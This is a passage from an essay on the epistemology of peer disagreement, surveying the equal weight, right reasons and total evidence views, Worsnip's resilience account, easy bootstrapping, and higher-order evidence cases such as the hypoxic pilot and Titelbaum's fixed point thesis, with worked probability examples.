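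Elga discusses a similar case in which you get $28 and your friend gets $280. You find her answer insane, which is one of the circumstances you should take into account. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if you disagreed with her *and* found her answer insane, you would very probably be right.

He then makes the case symmetrical. Your friend finds your answer as insane as you find hers, and in your many past disagreements of this kind, each of you has sheepishly conceded about half the time. He concludes that you should be no more confident in your answer than in hers, however crazy hers seems. The case is strange, but his verdict is plausible given that history.

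Bogardus (2009) also defends the equal weight view, but he finds both of these explanations inadequate. He proposes one based on the difference between knowing something from reports and knowing it by direct acquaintance.

### Lackey's colleague and the lottery ticket

Jennifer Lackey thinks extreme cases call for a different theory. In her best-known example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she and her colleague Harry are working out how many people from their department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she says that four will attend, since 2 + 2 = 4. Harry replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Lackey thinks it would be absurd to become less sure that 2 + 2 = 4, let alone to suspend judgment.

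On her *justificationist* view, how far you should move depends on how well justified your belief was before the disagreement. You should move a long way on the restaurant bill, because your belief that each share was $43 had only moderate support. Your belief that 2 + 2 = 4 had overwhelming support, so you should move little or not at all and conclude that Harry is not your peer, at least today.

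Harry may feel equally sure of himself, so Lackey has to explain why you are the one who can hold firm. She appeals to *personal information*, since you know much more about your own sincerity and alertness than about Harry's. You can tell that you aren't joking, and you have a fair idea of whether you are drunk or half asleep. Something has gone badly wrong with one of you, and you have ruled out more of the possible causes in your own case.

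Christensen's lottery case is a problem for the first part of Lackey's view. Your friend has a ticket in a million-ticket lottery, so you are 99.9999% confident that it lost. Each ticket has three six-digit numbers printed on it, and their sum is the number entered in the draw. You add up the numbers on her ticket and compare the result with the winning number in the newspaper, and they don't match. Then she does the same and says that she has won. Christensen thinks your confidence should fall a long way, provided you can rule out a joke.

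To see why, suppose that each of you adds wrongly 1% of the time, and that a wrong sum is equally likely to be any of a million numbers. If she won, she had a one-in-a-million ticket and you made a 1-in-100 mistake. If she lost, she made a 1-in-100 mistake, and it had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the winning number. These two possibilities are about equally unlikely, so the chance that she won is about 50%.

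This result depends heavily on the proviso about joking. If one in 10,000 people who check a losing ticket says it won, as a joke or through wishful thinking, the chance that your friend won is only about one in 10,000. Even so, that is 100 times the chance you gave her before anyone added anything, so strong justification doesn't by itself protect a belief from disagreement.

Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, adds that high starting confidence can explain why you end up confident, but not why you should lower your confidence so little. If you are very sure of something partly because you expect nobody to deny it, you should become much less sure when somebody does.

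### Rare errors and common ones

The appeal to personal information is more defensible, and conciliationists can accept it. What you know about your own sobriety doesn't depend on what 2 + 2 is, so Independence allows you to use it. Worsnip quotes a later paper in which Christensen makes the same appeal.

What you can tell about yourself matters far more in some cases than in others. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is currently joking, drugged or otherwise unreliable about 2 + 2, and that what you can tell about yourself lowers your own chance to one in 10 million. If exactly one of you is in such a state, it is about 1,000 times more likely to be Harry. You can therefore remain about 99.9% confident, which is slightly short of the complete firmness that Lackey had in mind.

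In the restaurant, the same advantage makes almost no difference. If each of you makes an ordinary slip in one calculation out of ten, a one-in-10,000 chance that your friend is joking or drugged raises the probability that you're right by less than a tenth of a percentage point. You also can't rule out an ordinary slip of your own, because slips feel like correct calculations.

This also explains how Harry could have seemed to be your peer. Before he spoke, you would have said, correctly, that each of you was practically certain to be right about 2 + 2. But one of you was 1,000 times more likely to be wrong than the other. As with Taylor and the warming planet, a tiny difference in overall reliability can matter a great deal once you disagree.

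In *Disagreement*, Oppy sorts the standard examples in a way that fits this. The cases where almost everyone thinks you should give ground involve limited tasks at which even experts often make mistakes, such as adding up a bill, reading a new watch, or naming a note played on a violin. In the cases where almost everyone thinks you can hold firm, somebody denies a basic judgment of perception, memory or elementary arithmetic. In one, three people who have shared an apartment for ten years are having lunch together when one says that another isn't there.

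You could be wrong about who is sitting across the table from you only if something had gone badly wrong with you, and Oppy suggests that you would be able to tell if it had. The dean on the quad was also a perceptual case, but people often overlook or misidentify someone at that distance, so it belongs with the restaurant case.

Personal information can fail to help even when both people are extremely reliable. Christensen imagines that you and a friend can both "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, as some people with savant syndrome can, and that you are both nearly always right. One number seems prime to you but not to her. You can rule out that you are drunk or joking, but if you can rule out the same things in her case, you should become less confident, even though you still seem to see the answer.

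### Kelly's Holocaust denier

Kelly objects to Independence with a case of Holocaust denial. You have a great deal of evidence that the Holocaust happened, and you meet a man, neither joking nor drugged, who denies it because he is grossly ignorant of that evidence. Kelly thinks once you set aside your reasons for believing the Holocaust happened, as Independence requires, you have little basis for discounting his opinion. You would then have to become much less confident that it happened, which is clearly wrong.

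A conciliationist can reply that you have more left to go on than Kelly suggests. Without deciding what the evidence shows, you can find out that the man is ignorant by asking him which documents and testimony he has read. If he is ignorant, he is no more your peer than someone who judges a restaurant bill without looking at it.

A denier who had read everything you have would be harder to deal with. But the equal weight view lets you consider other people's opinions as well as his. Elga points out that if 99 people you count as peers independently get the same answer to a sum, you should become extremely confident in it, even if you got a different one. Likewise, the historians who have studied the Holocaust agree that it happened. You can recognize their competence from their work on other events, so you can rely on their agreement without relying on your own reading of the documents.

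Kelly's objection is strongest when this reply is unavailable. Someone who had studied the documents alone and knew nothing of other people's opinions could not appeal to the historians. If that person met an equally well-read denier, Independence could require them to give up a belief that the documents overwhelmingly support.

### Worsnip and the lizards

Worsnip looks for one account that covers both ordinary and extreme cases. He imagines meeting David, another philosopher, at a conference in Washington. He knows nothing else about David, so his best guess is that they are about equally reliable. Then David warns him not to visit the White House because, he says, a sinister race of disguised lizards runs the government. It would be ridiculous to move halfway towards David's view. But if Worsnip calculates that a friend owes $21.74 for dinner and his friend Cat, whose arithmetic he knows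 well, says $22.74, it would be wrong to ignore her.

In Worsnip's view, the difference lies in how *resilient* your estimate of the other person's reliability is, meaning how much evidence it would take to change it. His estimate of Cat is resilient because it rests on many past dinners, while his estimate of David rests on a few minutes of small talk. How you should respond to a disagreement depends on *net resilience*, which is how much more resilient your estimate of yourself is than your estimate of the other person. When it is low, you should mostly revise your belief about the disputed claim, and when it is high, you should mostly revise your opinion of the other person. In most real disputes it is in between, and you should do some of each.

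Worsnip denies that this reasoning circularly assumes David is wrong in order to show that he is unreliable. Worsnip has two beliefs that no longer fit together, that lizards don't run the government and that David is reliable, and he gives up the one with less support. If that were circular, he argues, it would be equally circular to keep trusting David and start believing that lizards run the government.

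He discusses a challenge based on an example from Roger White. You know that you are 90% reliable on some yes-or-no question. Your friend is 85%, 90% or 95% reliable, and you have no idea which, so your best estimate for her is also 90%. Then you disagree. The chance of a disagreement was 22% if she is 85% reliable, 18% if she is 90% reliable and 14% if she is 95% reliable. The disagreement therefore makes it more likely that she is only 85% reliable, and your estimate for her should drop slightly, to about 89.3%.

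White and Worsnip agree about this, but White still thinks you should be only 50% confident that you are right. Worsnip replies that because the disagreement has lowered your estimate of her, you should use the lower estimate and remain somewhat more confident in your own answer.

On these numbers, White is right, as long as the two of you make mistakes independently. The chance that you would be right and she would be wrong was 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the chance of the reverse was the same. Those are the only ways to disagree, so each of you has a 50% chance of being right, even though you were unsure about her reliability. If you first lower your estimate of her reliability to 89.3% because of the disagreement, and then use that estimate to weigh the same disagreement, you count the disagreement twice and end up about 52% confident in your own answer.

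Worsnip can still be right about David. Perhaps one stranger in 1,000 holds a belief as wild as the one about lizards. You have no history of delusions, and nearly everyone you know agrees with you about the government, so your own chance of being that far wrong may be closer to one in a million. You would then be about 99.9% confident that David is the one mistaken. You would have called both of you reliable, but you were never equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about something so basic. Knowing little about David still matters, because you can't rule out that he is the one in 1,000. His case is then much like Harry's.

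### Evidence or accountability?

So far, your friend's answer of $45 has counted only as evidence. Fabienne Peter argued in 2013 that it is also a claim that one equal makes on another. Chaturvedi and Kashyap call this the accountability thesis and argue against it in *Conciliation without Command* (2026).

Peter draws on the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone is standing on your foot, you can point out that it hurts, which gives anyone a reason to want it to stop. You can also demand that he get off, and then part of his reason for moving is that you have the standing to demand it. Peter thinks peers who reason together have a similar standing. When your friend says $45, you have to take her answer seriously partly because the two of you are accountable to each other. This fits how people react to being ignored. If you dismissed her answer, she might feel insulted as well as think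 you careless.

Chaturvedi and Kashyap reply that you have just as much reason to change your mind when you are accountable to nobody. Suppose your friend writes "$45" on a napkin and goes home without learning that you did the sum too. When you find the napkin, you should lose as much confidence as if she were still at the table.

In another of their examples, Gargi, an expert logician, has a credence of 0.9 that a conclusion follows from some premises. Maitreyi, an equally good logician, has a credence of 0.1, so Gargi should move to 0.5. Now suppose there is no Maitreyi, and Gargi instead learns that she has taken a drug that makes her answers right only half the time. She should again move to 0.5, although in this version nobody has demanded anything of her.

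They also point out that another person's answer, like your sister's memory of the piano, is testimony as well as a reason to doubt yourself. Suppose a mathematics problem has four possible answers, 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28, and an equally reliable friend chooses 25. You should now think 25 is more likely than 23 or 29, and you can explain why without supposing that you owe her anything.

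Peter may no longer disagree. In 2019, she compared disagreement with a peer to ranking job applicants and then remembering that you have read about implicit bias. Both give you a reason to ask whether you trusted yourself too much, and in the bias case nobody is making a demand on you.

The napkin example shows that accountability can't be the only reason to change your mind, but it could be an additional reason when your friend is still at the table. Chaturvedi and Kashyap allow that people who reason together may have obligations to each other about how they do it. For example, you might owe your friend a recount even if you were sure she had made a mistake, because she has to pay a share too.

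## Two people who misread the evidence: does the quality of the reasoning still count?

On the equal weight view, if you divided the restaurant bill correctly and your friend added the wrong tip, you should both revise your beliefs by the same amount. Kelly has long rejected this because he thinks it should matter who reasoned well, though he has changed his mind about how much it matters.

### The right reasons view

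Suppose you and a colleague, both historians, have studied the same file about an old letter. You conclude that the letter is genuine, and she concludes that it is a forgery. The file supports your conclusion, but because you are equally able and have the same evidence, it may seem that neither of you has any reason to favor your own.

Kelly replied in 2005 that you and the other historian do differ, because you have read the file correctly and she has not. How well someone has judged the evidence is clearly relevant to whether you should trust their judgment. You can think you read this file better without thinking you are the better historian, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a particular game.

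On the *right reasons view*, whoever read the evidence correctly may keep their belief, and whoever misread it should change their mind, as they should have done before the two met. Michael Titelbaum later defended the view with a different argument, about whether people can rationally be mistaken about what rationality requires.

Your colleague's opinion still counts for something on this view. Kelly distinguished the claim that the letter is genuine from the claim that the file is good evidence that it is genuine. If a sensible person reads the file and decides the letter is forged, that is some evidence against the claim about the file, but Kelly doubted that it is also evidence against the claim about the letter.

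Kelly argued that treating your colleague's opinion as a further reason would count the same evidence twice. If you asked her why she thinks the letter is forged, she would mention the ink and the handwriting, not her own belief that it is forged. You have already considered the ink and the handwriting, so it seems wrong to add her opinion to the list. Kelly compared this to car insurance. Teenagers are more reckless drivers on average, so an insurer should take a driver's age into account. But if the insurer could observe directly how recklessly a particular teenager drives, the teenager's age would no longer matter.

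Kelly did not think this argument was decisive, and the comparison has a weak point, because his insurer observes the recklessness itself. You can see what is in the file, but you have to work out what it supports, and you may get that wrong. You are more like an insurer with a tracking device that is right 90% of the time. Suppose 30% of teenage drivers and 10% of older drivers are reckless, and the device flags a driver as reckless. The chance that the device is right is about 79% if the driver is a teenager, but only 50% if the driver is older. The insurer therefore still needs to know the driver's age, and using it doesn't count anything twice.

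Christensen explains why your colleague's opinion can be a reason for you but not for her. If you do a sum and get 43, learning that a reliable friend also got 43 should make you more confident. Noticing that you got 43 yourself shouldn't, because you can't use your own answer to check itself.

Kelly also had a fallback argument, which grants that opinions count as evidence about the letter. Your evidence then consists of the file, your opinion and your colleague's. The two opinions are about equally strong evidence for opposite conclusions, so the file still decides the matter, and it supports your view.

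But evidence that favors neither side can still undermine other evidence. In one of Christensen's examples, Jocko is in a museum and sees a painting that looks like a red rectangle. On his way out he reads a notice saying that the artist painted half the canvases red and half white, and lit the white ones so that they look red. The notice doesn't favor either color, but Jocko should now be only 50% confident that the painting is red, because it would have looked red anyway. Your colleague's disagreement may similarly undermine your reading of the file, though less drastically.

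### Moving to 0.8 when the evidence supports 0.3

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly raised a new objection to the equal weight view, crediting the objection to Aaron Bronfman. In his example, two peers misread the same long and complicated body of evidence. Suppose they are you and your colleague, and this time the file counts against the letter being genuine. The only rational credence that it is genuine is 0.3, but yours is 0.7 and hers is 0.9. You both accept the equal weight view, so when you compare notes you split the difference at 0.8.

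If rationality requires only that you split the difference, then 0.8 is now the rational credence. Yet before you met, neither of you was entitled to a credence above 0.3. Kelly imagines you asking each other for your reasons. You each recite the contents of the file, which count against the letter's being genuine. It is hard to believe that this exchange could entitle you both to be confident that it is genuine.

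Critics often complain that the equal weight view makes it too hard to hold rational opinions about religion or politics. Kelly doesn't mind that, since he suspects most of us are too confident about such things anyway. He thinks it is much worse that the view sometimes makes rational belief too easy, an objection philosophers call *easy bootstrapping*.

If you and your colleague were careful, you can both pass the loose standard throughout. You both failed the correct-support standard before you met. The dispute is about whether you pass it afterwards, when your evidence includes each other's opinions as well as the file.

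Kelly tries to extend the objection to a single person. If three peers should average three opinions and two peers should average two, then someone who has consulted nobody should presumably "average" one, their own. Any credence that a generally competent person happened to have would then be rational. Wang, in *The Total Evidence View as a Case for Conciliationism*, replies that someone who is right about 85% of the time in some field still has to look at the evidence and can't just believe whatever occurs to them. And if Christensen is right that your own opinion is not a check on itself, there is nothing to average until somebody else speaks. The objection is harder to answer when it involves two people.

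### Weighing both kinds of evidence

*More hope for conciliationism* (2025), a defense of the conciliatory view, describes the difficulty as a puzzle about ignoring evidence. You seem to ignore the file if you change your mind, and your colleague's opinion if you don't.

Kelly's solution is the *total evidence view*, on which what you should believe depends on both the file and the opinions of the people who have read it. Suppose the file supports a credence of 0.2. Your credence is 0.2 and your colleague's is 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. On the total evidence view, you should both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, so she has to move further than you.

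Kelly uses the example of a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture to explain why disagreement should change your confidence at all. The proof is sound, and she is rightly almost certain of it. She shows it to her colleagues one by one, and each independently tells her that it doesn't work. Once the whole profession has rejected it, she should be less confident than she was before she showed it to anyone, even though they are all wrong. Kelly argues that even the first colleague must have made some difference. If she could rationally ignore him, she would be just as confident when she met the second colleague and could ignore that colleague too, and so on through the whole profession.

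In 2005 he doubted, mainly because of the double-counting argument, that a peer's opinion affects what you should believe about the disputed claim when you already have all the peer's evidence. He now thinks it usually does. On his current view, reading the evidence correctly doesn't entitle you to keep your confidence entirely unchanged, but it still puts you in a better position than someone who misread it.

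Kelly gives two reasons for moving towards 0.5 when two peers disagree. The better one is that you can't be certain you read the file correctly, and your colleague's disagreement makes it less likely that you did. The other is that the two opinions balance each other but are still part of your total evidence, so a larger share of that evidence now favors suspending judgment. This reason is weaker because balanced evidence doesn't generally have that effect. If one witness's testimony multiplies the odds of guilt by four and another's divides them by four, a juror should end up where she started.

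He gives no formula for weighing the two kinds of evidence, because he thinks their weight depends on how much there is of each. When a friend says that everyone's share of dinner is $450, your evidence about the total bill far outweighs her opinion. At the other extreme, suppose someone reads out ten three-digit numbers while you and a friend each keep a running total in your head. You get 5,863 and she gets 5,883. Neither of you remembers the individual numbers, so the two totals are the only evidence you have left, and you should split the difference.

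As more peers independently give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence counts for less. Kelly notes that a religion gains no further support when its followers have more children who grow up to share it, because the children's opinions aren't independent. But if a large number of reliable people independently made the same mistake, he thinks it would be reasonable for them to believe the mistaken conclusion once they learned that the others had reached it too.

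This concession brings him closer to his opponents than his objection suggests. He can claim only that two people who have misread the evidence are too few to become rational by comparing notes, not that such people never can. He doesn't say how many would be enough. Others have also struggled to be precise. According to Bradley (2025) in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, attempts to say exactly how you should respond to evidence of your own mistakes have run into problems.

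### A rational response to misleading evidence

Christensen agrees with Kelly that it isn't rational for you and your colleague to end up with a credence of 0.8, but he denies that conciliationists have to say it is. As in the case of wishful thinking about the piano, you can respond correctly to your colleague's opinion without correcting the mistake you started with.

Kelly anticipated this kind of reply. In the case where the file supports 0.2, your credence was 0.2 and your colleague's was 0.8, and you have both moved to 0.5. You now have the same evidence and the same credence, so it is hard to see how yours could be rational and hers not.

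Wang responds with the example of an exam in which students have to work out several numbers and combine them. One student calculates them all. Another runs out of time, guesses the last one and happens to be right. They reach the same answer from the same question, but the second student's belief is less rational. The example shows that it matters how you reach a belief, but not that 0.5 is the right credence for either historian, which is the claim Kelly disputes.

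Christensen's better answer is that the same fact can bear differently on different people. He imagines taking part in a drug trial where he has a 50% chance of getting a pill that ruins his algebra without his noticing. This gives him a strong reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but it gives nobody else a reason to doubt theirs. Likewise, your colleague's 0.8 is a reason for you to doubt your own reading of the file, so you should move from 0.2 to 0.5. She has no such reason to stop at 0.5, because both the file and your opinion point her towards 0.2.

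Oddly, if you both did exactly what Christensen thinks you should, you would end at 0.5 and she would end at 0.2, so the person who misread the file would finish closer to what it supports. Christensen is comfortable with your ending at 0.5, because you read the file correctly and then received misleading evidence, and it is not irrational to respect misleading evidence.

Misleading evidence can also support a mistake. Suppose a logician writes a proof with a subtle error, and a colleague checks it carefully and approves it. If 70% of the logician's proofs are sound, and the colleague approves 95% of sound proofs and 20% of faulty ones, her approval should raise an outsider's confidence from 70% to about 92%. The approval is misleading, but it would be strange to ignore it. Kelly can hardly object, since in his own example a mathematician has to respect the misleading rejection of a sound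 proof.

Comparing notes can therefore make a mistaken conclusion more reasonable, but it doesn't follow that it can make 0.8 fully reasonable when the file supports 0.3. If anything, the logician makes Kelly's case look worse for his opponents. Christensen points out that if your credence is 0.92 and an equally good friend's is 0.91, you should usually become more confident, because her opinion makes it less likely that you blundered. By the same reasoning, two historians at 0.7 and 0.9 might have to end up above 0.8.

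### Does conciliation help only people who were already right?

A conciliationist could say that a rational belief requires both splitting the difference and having read the evidence correctly. You and your colleague would then have met only the first requirement, so your 0.8 would not be rational.

In *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping*, Tal objects that splitting the difference isn't always necessary. Suppose you have misread the file and your colleague hasn't. Hearing that she disagrees makes you think again, and you see your mistake and adopt her credence instead of moving halfway towards it. Your new belief seems perfectly rational. A conciliationist might insist that once you had misread the file, you were bound to break some rule whatever you did. Tal replies that it would be absurd to count correcting yourself as a second mistake.

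Another option, suggested by Brian Weatherson, is that only people who have read the evidence correctly have to conciliate. Cohen (2013), in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, thinks that something close to the equal weight view must be correct, and he is sympathetic to this restriction. The restriction deals with Kelly's case because you and your colleague had both misread the file, so neither of you has to conciliate.

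Tal argues that the restriction defeats the purpose of conciliating. He compares it to a rule that only cyclists who aren't going to crash have to wear helmets. You listen to peers because you might be the one who is mistaken. If at most one of you can be rational, then whenever the restricted rule applies to you, your peer is mistaken, and following the rule moves you away from what the original evidence supports. Christensen had recommended conciliation as a way of "coping with our known infirmities", but the restricted rule can't help with those.

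You also couldn't knowingly follow the rule. If you had good reason to believe that it applied to you, you would have good reason to believe that you had read the file correctly and your colleague had not, so you would have no reason to change your view. A permissivist can reply that both of you might have been rational, like Ruth and Omar. Tal answers that this would save the rule only if the evidence permitted widely different views in nearly every dispute.

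Schoenfield's work suggests a third option, treating conciliation as a rule about how to reason rather than about what the evidence supports. You could then reason correctly by moving to 0.8, even though the evidence doesn't support it. Tal thinks we could rationally ignore any rule of reasoning that leads us away from what the evidence supports. That seems hasty, given his own example. It makes sense to wear a helmet on every ride because you can't tell which ride will end in a crash, and a habit of conciliating might be worth having for the same reason. Tal accepts that the habit could be useful but compares it to getting enough sleep, which also helps people reason well but isn't a requirement of rationality.

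### Can you follow the advice to trust the correct reading?

The total evidence view has a similar problem. How far you should move toward your colleague's opinion depends on whether you read the file correctly, and each of you thinks your own reading is correct.

Kelly denies that this puts you in the same position. If you believe something because you recognize that the file supports it, you are also justified in thinking that it does. Your colleague can't recognize that the file supports the opposite, because it doesn't. You can also ask for her reasons and see that they are bad, whereas you can't usually see why a thermometer gives a wrong reading. Kelly admits that "no magic red light" goes on when you read the evidence correctly, and that being right may feel the same as being wrong. But he denies that your evidence is good only if it could persuade her. If that were true, a skeptic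 who refused to count anything as evidence could never lose an argument.

He is right about the skeptic. But "trust the correct reading" can be a standard for judging people or advice for them to follow. It works as a standard, since someone who knew what the file supported could say you had judged it better than your colleague. As advice, it has the same fault as "hold firm if you know" in the window case, because you and your colleague would both think you were following it.

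Suppose you and your colleague have many disagreements in which one of you has the credence the evidence supports and the other is 0.6 away from it. Each of you is correct half the time. We can score each final credence by its squared distance from the correct one, so lower scores are better.

| What you both do | Average score when one of you was correct | Average score in Kelly's case (0.3, 0.7, 0.9) |
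| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold firm | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Move a quarter of the way to the other's credence | 0.11 | 0.2525 |
| Split the difference | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Splitting the difference helps a lot when only one of you was wrong, but hardly at all when you were both wrong in the same direction. In Kelly's case, it even moves you, the less mistaken of the two, further from 0.3.

Sometimes you can find out who is less reliable without relying on your own reading of the evidence. In another of Kelly's examples, someone in your seminar seems sensible at the first meeting, but in later weeks you disagree often and their arguments strike you as flimsy. Kelly thinks you may reasonably stop regarding them as a peer if the arguments really are flimsy. Christensen thinks the number of disagreements alone can be enough. He imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are only 1% accurate.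 You have good reason to believe yours is one of the accurate ones, but a stranger's almanac contradicts it.

If the entries answer yes-or-no questions and the errors are independent, yours has only about a 60% chance of being right the first time the stranger's almanac contradicts it. But if the two almanacs disagree on the first three questions you check, the chance that yours was right about the first one is more than 99%. Two accurate almanacs would almost never disagree three times in a row, so the stranger's is very probably one of the bad ones. You can work this out without assuming that any particular entry in yours is correct. But you need some prior reason to trust your own almanac more than the stranger's, and two historians who know each other to be equally good have no such reason.

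The historians can, however, go back to the file together. Kelly says that in the case of the ten numbers, you and your friend can go through the list step by step if whoever read it out has kept it, and whichever of you made the mistake will presumably find it. A file about an old letter is harder to check than a sum, and the historians may still disagree afterwards. But if they have both misread it, only another look at the evidence is likely to bring their confidence down to 0.3.

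## The pilot short of oxygen: is a mistake about rationality itself irrational?

The two historians could reread the file, but rereading helps less if you have reason to think your own mind is failing. In the standard example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99, but she has to calculate which. She concludes that she has enough, which is the answer they support. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

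If Aisha takes this seriously, she will think there is a 50% chance that the instruments support "enough fuel" to 0.99 and a 50% chance that they support it only to 0.01, which averages to 0.5. If pilots at her altitude were right 80% of the time, the average would be about 0.79. Both figures assume that she considered the two answers equally likely before calculating. If she knew instead that nine in ten pilots on this route have enough fuel, a calculation no better than a coin toss should leave her confidence at about 0.9.

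A peer's disagreement can put you in the same position. If you and a friend disagree about a yes-or-no question, and you are equally likely to be right when you disagree, your answer has only an even chance of being right. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* distinguishes two ways of going wrong: having incomplete information and misusing the information you have. Disagreement and altitude both give you reason to suspect misuse. Aisha's case is simpler, though, because her altimeter reading is not evidence about fuel, whereas a friend's answer is also testimony about the question.

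Doubts like Aisha's differ from ordinary doubts about misleading appearances. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you should doubt that the wall is red. But you can still think that its appearance was good evidence before you knew about the lamp, and that you responded to it well. Aisha has to wonder whether her instruments ever supported her conclusion. Her altitude would also have cast doubt on the opposite conclusion if she had reached it, while the lamp gives you no reason to doubt that a wall is white.

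### Three ways to respond

Aisha could lower her confidence to about 0.5, as a conciliationist would after a disagreement. If 100 pilots in her position all trusted their calculations, and 50 of them didn't have enough fuel, about 25 of those 50 would run out over the ocean. And if Aisha could rely on her calculation, she could argue that the altitude can't have affected her, because she got the answer the instruments support. That argument would be as circular as using your own division of a restaurant bill to show that your friend made the mistake.

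The problem with Aisha lowering her confidence, as Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued, is that her instrument readings haven't changed. This is clearest if the readings *entail* that she has enough fuel. Learning her altitude adds to her evidence without removing anything, so her total evidence still entails that she has enough. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, Aisha has to believe it. But if rationality also requires her to suspend judgment because of the altitude, she can't meet both requirements.

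We could add an exception to the rule for people who have reason to doubt their reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that people can also have reason to doubt the revised rule, so we would need another exception, and so on. A single enormous rule could give the right response to every possible situation, but she thinks it would be too complex for anyone to grasp. It would also have to be immune to doubt, and if we allow that, we could just as well have said that the simple rule about entailment was immune. Darren Bradley defends the enormous rule. Its complexity is not a decisive objection, since a rule could describe which beliefs are rational even if nobody could consult it while flying.

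Aisha could instead stay at 0.99 and also believe that 0.99 is rational. This is the counterpart of Kelly's old right reasons view. After all, her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, and she read the instruments correctly. However, it looks dogmatic to carry on as before after learning that half of all pilots in her condition get the sum wrong. If she set off for Hawaii with a plane full of passengers, we would think her irresponsible.

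The remaining option is to stay at 0.99 while believing that 0.99 is probably *not* rational. Philosophers call this level-splitting. Aisha's belief about the fuel follows the instruments, and her belief about her own reasoning follows the altimeter, so she ignores none of her evidence. But she then has to think something like "I have enough fuel, but my evidence probably doesn't show that I do". This is *epistemic akrasia*, holding a belief that you yourself judge to be irrational. (*Akrasia* is the Greek word for acting against your better judgment.)

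Sophie Horowitz argues that level-splitting leads to absurd reasoning. Suppose Aisha does ten unrelated calculations at this altitude and stays 99% confident in each answer. She should then be about 90% confident that she got all ten right. If she were right only half the time, the chance of getting all ten right would be less than one in 1,000, so she could conclude without checking any of her answers that hypoxia doesn't affect her.

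Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, discuss two more of Horowitz's objections. If you believe something that you think your evidence doesn't support, it seems you must think you were lucky to get it right. You must also think your evidence is misleading, when you could simply revise the belief.

Turnbull and Sampson defend a milder kind of level-splitting. Peyton thinks it is wrong to eat animals. Her peer Brenna thinks it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it, which Peyton considers irrelevant. Turnbull and Sampson argue that Peyton can rationally believe that eating animals is wrong while granting that the considerations Brenna counts as relevant don't support that belief. They see this as a way to hold firm with some humility. But Peyton still thinks that the considerations *she* counts as relevant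 support her view, so she is not akratic. This makes her belief easy to defend, but it also means her case is of little help to Aisha, who doubts her own reasoning.

*Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* proposes that people in Aisha's position should recheck their reasoning but may rationally keep their belief. This is sensible advice if she can descend, breathe for a while and redo the sum. The duty to recheck also makes staying confident somewhat less reckless. But if she must decide immediately whether to turn back, she still needs to know how far to trust her answer.

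### Titelbaum's argument

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum starts from the widely held view that akrasia is irrational and derives a much more surprising claim, the *fixed point thesis*: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." Misleading evidence can make false beliefs about fuel or pianos rational, but Titelbaum denies that false beliefs about what rationality requires can be rational.

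He judges all of a person's attitudes together, given their situation, including their evidence. He calls a set of attitudes *permissible* if it has no rational flaw. An attitude is *required* if every permissible set includes it, and *forbidden* if none does. His premise, the *Akratic Principle*, is that no permissible set contains both an attitude and the belief that one's situation forbids that attitude. The principle doesn't specify which of the two is mistaken.

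Applied to Aisha, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose her situation requires her to believe that she has enough fuel, but also permits her to think that this belief is forbidden.
2. Then at least one permissible set of attitudes includes the thought that the belief is forbidden.
3. If that set leaves out the belief about the fuel, the belief is not required, which contradicts step 1.
4. If that set includes the belief about the fuel, it is akratic, so it is not permissible, which contradicts step 2.
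5. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

If rationality requires you to believe something, then, it can't also permit you to think that the belief is forbidden.

That covers only one kind of mistake, about your own present situation. Titelbaum also asks what a rule permitting such mistakes would look like. Suppose rationality required you to believe whatever a reliable authority told you. Such an authority might tell you that believing anything on authority is irrational. If you followed the rule, you would believe this on authority while thinking it irrational to do so.

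Making an exception only for statements that contradict the rule itself doesn't solve the problem. Suppose you can see that you have hands, and an authority tells you that either it is irrational to believe anything on authority or you have no hands. This statement doesn't contradict the rule, so you have to believe it. Since you can see your hands, you infer that it is irrational to believe anything on authority, and you are akratic again. Titelbaum concludes that the exception has to cover every falsehood about what rationality requires. An exception covering only falsehoods about your *own* situation would also prevent akrasia, but he thinks it would be ad hoc, because you work out what a situation requires in the same way whether or not it is yours. This step is less secure than the five-step proof, because it relies on a judgment about which exceptions are arbitrary.

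The thesis applies only to truths you could know by reflection alone. If Frank has written a requirement of rationality on a napkin and you misread his handwriting, you have a false belief about what rationality requires, but you aren't necessarily irrational. The thesis does cover Aisha's doubt, because she knows the instrument readings but is unsure what they support.

Titelbaum offers a precedent from logic for how a ban on a *combination* of attitudes could dictate what anyone should believe about a particular subject. You should be at least as confident that the Yankees will play in the World Series as that they will win it, because winning entails playing. In general, you should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. This rule concerns how beliefs fit together, but every claim entails every logical truth, so you should be at least as confident of each logical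 truth, such as "either it is raining or it isn't", as of anything else you believe.

### Greg, Ben and a thousand experts

So far, someone who thinks Aisha should drop to 0.5 can agree with Titelbaum. The readings alone may have required 0.99, and the readings together with the altitude may require 0.5. She would then have no false belief about what her situation now requires.

Titelbaum tries to rule this out with a case of disagreement. Greg and Ben are peers with the same evidence, which entails the answer to an arithmetic problem. Greg gets it right and Ben miscalculates. If Greg should suspend judgment when he hears Ben's answer, he should surely do the same if he meets 100 experts who agree with Ben. If he then meets another 900, he should presumably adopt Ben's answer. But the experts will also tell him that the evidence entailed Ben's answer all along, and it would be strange to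 trust them about the answer but not about that. Greg would then have a false belief about what his original evidence required, and by the fixed point thesis he would be irrational. Titelbaum thinks these cases lie on a continuum, so he concludes that Greg shouldn't change his mind for 100 experts or for Ben either.

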